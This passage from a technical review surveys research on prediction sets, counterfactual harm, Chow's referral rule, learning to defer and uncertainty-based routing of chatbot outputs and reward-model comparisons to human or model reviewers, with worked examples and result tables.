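Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment published in 2022 by Babbar and colleagues, in which people reported trusting conformal sets more than single labels and finding them more useful. The experiment had only 15 people per group, too few to detect a realistic difference in accuracy. Other research reviewed by Zhang and colleagues found that information about uncertainty can increase trust when it is easy to process and reduce trust when it is ambiguous and takes effort to interpret.

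### Forcing people to choose from the set

People who are free to ignore a set have to judge when it is wrong. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether removing this freedom improves accuracy. In the strict system, people had to choose a label from the set. In the lenient system, they could also select "Other" and then pick any remaining label. Both systems allowed any label if the set was empty.

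The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 noisy images into 16 categories. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier alone 84.8%. The strict system was more accurate than the lenient one at every competitive error rate.

With a strict system and no empty sets,

accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the set contains the correct label

If 92% of the sets contain the right label, and people choose correctly from 96% of those sets, overall accuracy is 88.3%, higher than that of either the people or the classifier in the study. However, a set with one label leaves the person no choice, so part of any gain comes from automation. If every set had one label, the people would contribute nothing and accuracy would equal the classifier's 84.8%.

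The strict system works better if people often reject sets that contain the correct label. Suppose people choose a label outside the set in 100 of 1,000 cases. In 70 of these, the set contains the correct label, so their answer is wrong. In the other 30, the set omits the correct label, and they find it 20 times. Forcing them to choose from the set would lose those 20 correct answers, but if they then chose correctly in 40 of the 70 cases, the net gain would be 20 correct answers.

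Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result by comparing two counts from the lenient system. Cases where people answered wrongly although the set contained the correct label outnumbered cases where they answered correctly although the set omitted it. But the first count includes people who chose a wrong label from the set, which a strict system wouldn't prevent, so the direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

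Whether this result applies elsewhere depends on how much people know that the classifier hasn't learned. In this study, the classifier was better than the people. For many species in the plant photographs discussed earlier, standard conformal sets usually omitted the correct label. A botanist who had to choose from those sets would usually be wrong about those species, even if they recognized the plant.

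#### Finding the best set size

A strict system needs sets small enough to make the choice easy but large enough to contain the correct label. With 120 calibration images, there are 120 possible thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore assume counterfactual monotonicity, which means that a person who would choose correctly from a large set would also choose correctly from any smaller set that still contains the correct label.

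One answer then provides information about many thresholds:

1. Show a person the set produced by the middle threshold.
2. If they choose correctly, count them as correct for every smaller set that contains the label, and wrong for every smaller set that omits it.
3. If they choose incorrectly although the set contains the label, count them as wrong for every larger set.
4. If the set omits the label, count them as wrong for every smaller set.
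5. Repeat with the thresholds that remain undecided.

Each answer settles at least half of the remaining thresholds, so about seven answers can replace 120. After each full round, the algorithm discards any threshold that is clearly worse than another. For m thresholds, this reduces the bound on the total number of correct answers lost during the search by a factor of about √(m / log m), or about 5 for 120 thresholds.

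Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different set. The data support a weaker version, since people were more accurate on average with smaller sets that contained the correct label, except on easy images. When the researchers scrambled the data to violate the assumption on every image, one version of the method still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

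### Harm to people who would have been right alone

A strict system can raise average accuracy while causing some people to make errors they would not have made alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. If a system causes such errors in 3% of decisions and corrects 15%, accuracy rises by 12 points, but that figure doesn't show how many decisions were harmed.

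Under counterfactual monotonicity, a set that contains the correct label never causes harm, because narrowing the options can't make a correct person wrong. The harm rate is then

P(right alone and label outside the set)

A developer can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system by collecting people's unaided answers and checking which correct answers fall outside the sets. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues starts from the answers of people who already use the system, so measuring harm that way might require exposing people to it first.

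The weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that narrowing a set while keeping the correct label doesn't lower people's average accuracy. It gives only bounds on the harm rate H:

P(right alone, label outside) ≤ H ≤ P(right alone, label outside) + P(wrong alone, label inside)

The lower bound holds because a person who must choose from a set without the correct label is certain to be wrong. The upper bound holds because average accuracy doesn't fall when the set contains the correct label, so in those cases the system can't make more people wrong than it makes right. Everyone it makes right would have been wrong without it, which gives the last term.

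The bounds can be far apart. Suppose people alone are right in 760 of 1,000 cases, and the sets contain the correct label in 950. If people alone are right in 30 of the 50 cases that the sets miss, the lower bound is 3%. People alone are wrong in 220 of the other 950 cases, and adding these to the 30 gives an upper bound of 25%. A hospital might accept a harm rate of 3% but not 25%.

Straitouri and colleagues use these results to choose sets whose average harm stays below a limit the developer specifies. Using human predictions from two studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. Smaller sets make the choice easier but exclude the correct label more often, while a set containing every label never excludes it but doesn't help people choose.

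Displays can also cause harm when people are free to ignore them. The harm rate is at least as large as the fall in accuracy, because each lost correct answer is one the person would have given alone. On Zhang and colleagues' hard corrupted images with the largest sets, accuracy was 52.2% without predictions and 30.1% with the top ten labels. If the two groups were equally able, the list of ten harmed at least 22% of decisions on those images. Since both kinds of assistance can cause harm, the strict system's real disadvantage is that people cannot correct a bad set.

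### Is there a best way to use a set?

Hullman and colleagues raised a more basic objection, mentioned earlier, that a set doesn't rank its labels, so someone who wants the best result on average has no single correct way to use it.

For example, suppose a moderation classifier outputs {threat, insult} for 1,000 messages. In one deployment, 700 are threats, 250 are insults and 50 are harmless. In another, 250 are threats, 700 are insults and 50 are harmless. The set has 95% coverage in both, but always answering "threat" is right 70% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Someone who picks a label from the set at random is right 47.5% of the time in both.

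Hullman and colleagues measure the value of a display by how much it could reduce the expected loss of an ideal decision maker. Someone who knows exactly how inputs relate to labels gains nothing from a prediction set, because they can already learn everything in it from the input. Someone who knows only how often each label occurs with each set can gain, but users rarely have those statistics. How people with incomplete knowledge should use a set depends on what they do know.

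Real users have several strategies. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants decided on a label and then checked whether it was in the set. Others read the set first and considered only the labels in it. Some may have used the set as a hint, looking for labels similar to those in it. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews from 2022 in which clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that made a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

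The experiments show that people can benefit from sets even without a single correct rule for using them. The participants also saw the image or text, so they could rank the labels themselves. Checking a few labels also takes much less effort than considering 1,000, which is a good reason to use sets for tasks with many labels, provided the sets stay small.

The results also show that sets without a ranking can leave out useful information. On GoEmotions, people with unranked sets were right 59.1% of the time, while always choosing the classifier's top label would have been right 67.2% of the time. Unless a set contained a single label, it didn't show people which label was the top one. A ranking might not have helped, because people might not have followed it. None of these experiments compared the same sets with and without probabilities, which would be the most direct test of the objection.

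If a doctor learns something from talking with the patient that was not in the model's input, the model's probability is no longer the right one for the doctor's decision, even if it is calibrated. Prediction sets have the same limit. Hullman and colleagues argue that the ideal display would combine the model's information with the doctor's, but this requires knowing what the doctor knows.

Hullman and colleagues also criticize accuracy as a measure of decision quality. It counts a sound judgment as a mistake when the unlikely happens, as when a doctor correctly judges that a skin condition is most likely melanoma but the patient has psoriasis. It also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a melanoma is worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The first problem matters less for photographs of objects, whose labels aren't a matter of chance. The second limits all three experiments,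 because they scored every mistake equally. Participants therefore had no reason to use the worst-case rule described earlier, although the theoretical case for sets is strongest when people follow that rule.

Evidence from clinicians is less direct. Straitouri and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues of a Google tool that uses patient history and images of skin conditions to suggest possible diagnoses. Physicians and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases. This result suggests such a tool can help professionals, but the study doesn't isolate the benefit of suggesting several conditions rather than just one.

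### How to test a probability range

None of these three experiments showed people a range for a probability. Conformal sets add labels but usually leave out the probabilities, so the results provide little evidence about the value of probability intervals, credal sets or second-order distributions. A direct test would show everyone the same point probability, such as "60% likely to be a threat", and show some people a range as well, such as "plausible range 30% to 85%" or "58% to 62%".

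The results would depend on the task. Only the mean probability matters for a single immediate decision, so a test like the labelling experiments could show no benefit even if the ranges were excellent. It could still show harm, for instance if people ignored a useful 60% because the range around it was wide.

A range should help people combine the model's probability with their own evidence, because it indicates how much weight to give that probability. Researchers could give participants the outcomes of some similar cases, show only some participants the range, and measure how close each participant's final estimate is to the one obtained by pooling all the evidence.

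## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

A classifier that screens a chatbot's outputs usually allows or blocks most of them itself and refers a small share to human reviewers. A reward model can similarly pass some comparisons to annotators or to a slower, more accurate judge. Reviews are expensive, so intervals, sets and second-order distributions are useful here only if they lead to a better choice of cases for review than a point probability does.

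### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the standard rule for referral, often called rejection, in 1970. The classifier should reject a case when the expected loss of its best action is greater than the loss from rejecting. If every error has a loss of 1 and every rejection has a loss of d, it rejects when its highest label probability is below 1 − d.

Suppose that allowing a harmful output carries a loss of 10 and blocking a harmless one carries a loss of 4. If the probability of harm is p, the expected loss is 10p for allowing the output and 4(1 − p) for blocking it. These are equal at p = 2/7, or about 0.29, so the classifier should allow outputs below that point and block those above it. If a review carries a loss of 1 and always finds the right answer, every output with p between 0.10 and 0.75 should go to a reviewer. If a review carries a loss of more than 2.86, no output is worth reviewing.

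A referral curve shows how well a classifier picks its cases. One sorts the outputs from most to least uncertain, refers a growing share from the top, and plots the error rate on the remaining outputs against the share referred. If the probabilities are correct and every error costs the same, no other order gives a lower curve than Chow's rule. A second version of the curve includes the reviewers' mistakes:

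team error = share kept × classifier's error rate on those + share referred × reviewers' error rate on those

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, report points on both curves. Their AI model checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. It rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. People then took over checking the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less.

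| Share referred to people | AI's error rate on the rest | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| 14.6% | about 8% | 89.3% |
| 100% | – | 80.6% |

As the AI refers more of the difficult sentences to people, its error rate on the remaining sentences falls. Team accuracy first rises and then falls, because people are less accurate than the AI on the sentences that are easy for it.

### What a reviewer can learn

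Suppose two outputs each have a 0.25 chance of harm. Allowing either one has an expected loss of 2.5 and blocking it has a loss of 3, so the classifier would allow both. For the first output, long experience has established that 25% of such outputs cause harm. For the second, the rate of harm is either 0.05, with probability 0.75, or 0.85, with probability 0.25, which also averages to 0.25.

Some reviewers can learn only the rate of harm. A chemist may recognize the kind of question a user has asked, and so know how often answers to such questions lead to harm, but can't know what this user will do. The chemist would allow the second output if the rate were 0.05, for an expected cost of 0.5, and block it if the rate were 0.85, for an expected cost of 4 × 0.15 = 0.6. These rates have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the overall expected cost is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525. Other reviewers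 can determine the true answer, such as whether an output contains someone's home address.

| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost without a review | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Saving if the reviewer learns only the rate | 0 | 1.975 |
| Saving if the reviewer sees the truth | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The point probability is therefore enough for deciding referrals if the reviewer sees the truth, because both outputs are then equally worth reviewing, but it can't distinguish a valuable review from a useless one if the reviewer learns only the rate. Most real reviewers are somewhere between these two cases.

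Even for the chemist, the width of a range is only a rough guide to the value of a review. If the rate were either 0.6 or 0.9, the chemist would block the output either way, so a review would not reduce the expected loss. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 is narrower, but a review reduces the expected loss by 0.6 if the two ends are equally likely, because the best action changes at a rate of 0.29. Calculating this reduction requires a second-order distribution, because an interval or credal set doesn't assign weights to the possible rates.

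### Whether other measures pick different cases

Some of the richer representations of uncertainty can't separate the two outputs in the example. With two labels, a standard conformal set contains both exactly when the higher probability is low enough. Sending a person the outputs with two-label sets therefore selects the same outputs as sending the same number with the lowest top probability.

With more labels, ranking by set size can change the order of review. With a cutoff probability of 0.15, label probabilities of (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) give a set of two labels, and (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) give a set of four. A rule based on set size would send the second case for review first, although the classifier's top label has a 50% chance of being wrong in both. The new order is therefore no better if the aim is to find errors.

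If the example's two outputs have equal scores, Venn–Abers intervals can't distinguish them either. Ensemble disagreement can, if the members agree about the first output and disagree about the second.

A fair experiment would give every rule the same number of reviews and the same reviewers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, made a comparison that goes part of the way. They collected answers to 3,957 safety-related questions from online raters, in committees of three, and from several AI models. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, they compared several ways of estimating confidence:

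- SWAG-LoRA approximates a distribution over the weights of a small adapter, samples from it, and averages the resulting predictions.
- A linear probe predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct.
- Confidence LoRA is a separate adapter trained to make the same prediction from the question, the reasoning and the answer.

The team used Qwen's answer unless the people were more confident. The table shows accuracy on the six data sets for which SWAG-LoRA gave scores. "Perfect choice" is the share of questions that Qwen, the people or both answered correctly.

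| Data set | Qwen | People | SWAG-LoRA | Linear probe | Confidence LoRA | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attune (preferred replies) | 41.0% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 48.3% | 41.0% | 62.1% |
| CulturalBench (cultural facts) | 61.5% | 71.2% | 65.3% | – | 71.4% | 81.4% |
| Liar's Bench (deceptive models) | 36.9% | 46.9% | 44.7% | 47.7% | 46.9% | 53.9% |
| Diff-Aware (fair treatment of groups) | 48.3% | 37.9% | 48.3% | 46.6% | 39.7% | 65.5% |
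| SafeAgentBench (unsafe plans) | 76.9% | 84.7% | 82.0% | 82.6% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by agents) | 63.8% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 66.7% | 83.8% |

SHADE-Arena was the only data set on which the Bayesian method beat both Qwen and the people. Confidence LoRA did equally well there, despite having scores for only 63 of the 105 questions. No training questions came from SHADE-Arena or CulturalBench, so both also test how well the methods work on data that differs from their training data. On CulturalBench, the Bayesian method was well behind Confidence LoRA.

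This comparison doesn't settle whether disagreement is a better basis for referral. The methods weren't limited to the same number of referrals. On CulturalBench, for example, Confidence LoRA's accuracy is almost the same as that of people alone, as it would be if it referred nearly every question to them. Also, the SWAG-LoRA column uses the averaged confidence, a point score, rather than the spread between the sampled predictions.

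### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral, but reviewers are better at some cases than at others. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, trains the referral rule on cases with both a true label and a reviewer's answer. If reviews are free and all errors cost the same, the best rule is to refer a case when

P(reviewer is right | input) > the classifier's highest label probability

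If the classifier's confidence is 70% and reviewers are right about 60% of similar cases, it should decide the case itself. If its confidence is 90% on a message in teenage slang and reviewers are right about 97% of such messages, it should refer the message to a reviewer.

Shi and colleagues express the same idea as a count of gains and losses. Compared with using the AI alone, referral changes accuracy by

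share referred with the reviewer right and the AI wrong − share referred with the reviewer wrong and the AI right

In the data, the committees were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of questions, while the reverse was true of 15.5%. Referring every question to the committees would therefore lower accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%. Referring only the questions that the committees got right and Sonnet got wrong would raise it to 78.0%. A rule that referred half of those questions, along with a third of the ones that only Sonnet got right, would gain only about 1.2 points.

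They also used 794 questions to train a rule that predicts from Qwen's activations when people would do better. The rule was more accurate than both Qwen and the people on two of eight data sets. On four others, it was exactly as accurate as people alone, which suggests that it sent them every question. It is much easier to know which source is better on average for a type of question than to know which is right about a particular question.

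### Rating teams that divide work by confidence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists combining human and AI labels, which it calls hybridisation, as one way to oversee AI systems. Recent attempts to combine the labels using a single confidence value have had mixed results.

In Jain and colleagues' study, combining people with the AI improved accuracy because people did better than the AI on the sentences referred to them. On those 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. This gain of 10.8 points raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but it is probably slightly overestimated because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences.

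Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found almost no gain on a more varied set of questions. They compared several rules, including one that referred a question when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, one that also required the people's confidence to be high, and one that required the AI's confidence to be both below a threshold and lower than the people's. On 952 test questions, people alone were right 49.9% of the time, GPT-5-mini 68.9% and the best human-AI team 69.3%. The team's lead over GPT-5-mini was about four questions, and the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

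This is partly because the questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. On 122 test questions drawn from those with the lowest AI confidence, people were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%. On the deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC of about 0.50).

Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement because people and AI were about equally accurate and often made different mistakes. They tested 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing. Even when they chose the best referral rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the human–AI teams were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, while agreement within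 the human committees had an AUC of only 0.64.

Calibration can make an AI's confidence comparable with a person's, but a method that preserves the order of the confidence values can't improve how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats this separation as a distinct quantity in its model of human–AI teams, alongside the person's and the AI's accuracy and the correlation between their errors.

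Reviewers' ability can also change. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' study, when the raters had more practice, their individual accuracy without assistance was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. A threshold fitted to the first round would have referred too few sentences if the raters also improved on sentences just above that threshold. What reviewers see matters too. In Shi and colleagues' data, committees shown Sonnet's suggestions corrected its errors less often than unassisted committees did.

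None of these studies shows that a second-order distribution would have worked better than a point confidence. Such a distribution might help with confident wrong answers if its spread were large for them. It would not help where the reviewers know no more than the AI.

Any uncertainty measure will miss some confident errors, so a team should also review a small random sample of the outputs not referred to a person. If 6 of 200 sampled outputs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The sample also provides labels for cases the referral rule would never have selected.

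### Choosing comparisons for people to label

Developers of reward models can use uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses annotators should compare. This serves a different purpose from referral because the annotator's choice becomes training data and so affects the scores of other responses too.

*RewardUQ* describes work that selects pairs by an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, such as ensemble disagreement. It also describes work that uses only the reward margin, which is the difference between the two point rewards. A margin-based rule picks pairs with a margin near zero, where the predicted preference probability is close to 0.5.

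The margin rule can waste labels on pairs over which people are evenly split. If a Beta(a, b) distribution describes the preference probability, one more label reduces its variance by an expected fraction of 1/(a + b + 1). This reduction is about 33% for Beta(1, 1) but only 0.1% for Beta(500, 500).

But the margin still contains useful information. Take a reward model with a single feature, and let d be the difference in that feature between two responses and p the predicted preference probability. In the full Laplace approximation, comparing the responses adds

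p(1 − p) · d²

to the precision of the feature's weight. A familiar pair with d = 1 and p = 0.5 adds 0.25. An unusual pair with d = 10 adds 25 if p is 0.5, but only 0.1 if p is 0.999, because the annotator's choice is then almost certain in advance. A good selection rule should therefore use both the uncertainty and the margin.

Bickford Smith and colleagues' results favor taking epistemic uncertainty into account when choosing training data for classifiers. For reward models, *RewardUQ* cites several studies that use uncertainty to reduce labelling costs, but notes that most of them use a single uncertainty method without systematically comparing it with others. Its own measures of accuracy and calibration don't show how many labels a method would save.

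### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

The reviewer can also be another model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before choosing the better response. Their reward model reads both responses together and outputs one preference score, which avoids the arbitrary constant in separate rewards. It uses the SNGP design to calculate an uncertainty

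u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a list of features of the pair, Σ measures how poorly the training data determine the weights on those features, and λ is a scaling factor. The value is close to 1 for pairs similar to the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. If u exceeds a threshold, the judge decides.

The reward model was trained on 6,766 comparisons and tested on two benchmarks that differ from the training data. The baseline sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

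| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Random pairs sent | Uncertain pairs sent | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending only the uncertain pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the improvement from sending every pair, with less than half the calls. It took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 for all pairs. Sending random pairs took 541 seconds, less than sending uncertain ones because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs. Selecting by uncertainty did not beat random selection in every category. On RewardBench's safety questions, random selection reached 91.6% and selection by uncertainty 90.0%, while on RM-Bench's safety questions selection by uncertainty was ahead by 92.7% to 91.6%.

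The same method brought smaller gains when Xu, Lu and colleagues used it to train a language model. Without the judge, the model won 28.1% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of training comparisons to the judge raised this to 29.8%, while sending a random 17.5% raised it to 28.5%.

These experiments use nearly equal budgets and unfamiliar data, but they show only that choosing pairs by uncertainty is better than choosing them at random. They don't test the obvious rule based on point scores, which is to send the judge the pairs with the smallest margins. Xu, Lu and colleagues argue that a judge can do little about aleatoric uncertainty, but this assumes that the judge, like the chemist, learns only the rate. In the benchmarks' maths and coding questions, one response is correct and a strong judge can often tell which, so a small margin may be reason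 enough to send the pair.

There is some evidence that u contains information the margin lacks. Among pairs with similar margins, u was higher on the two benchmarks than on data like the training set. Sending reviewers the same number of pairs chosen by margin and by u would show whether choosing by u finds more of the reward model's errors.
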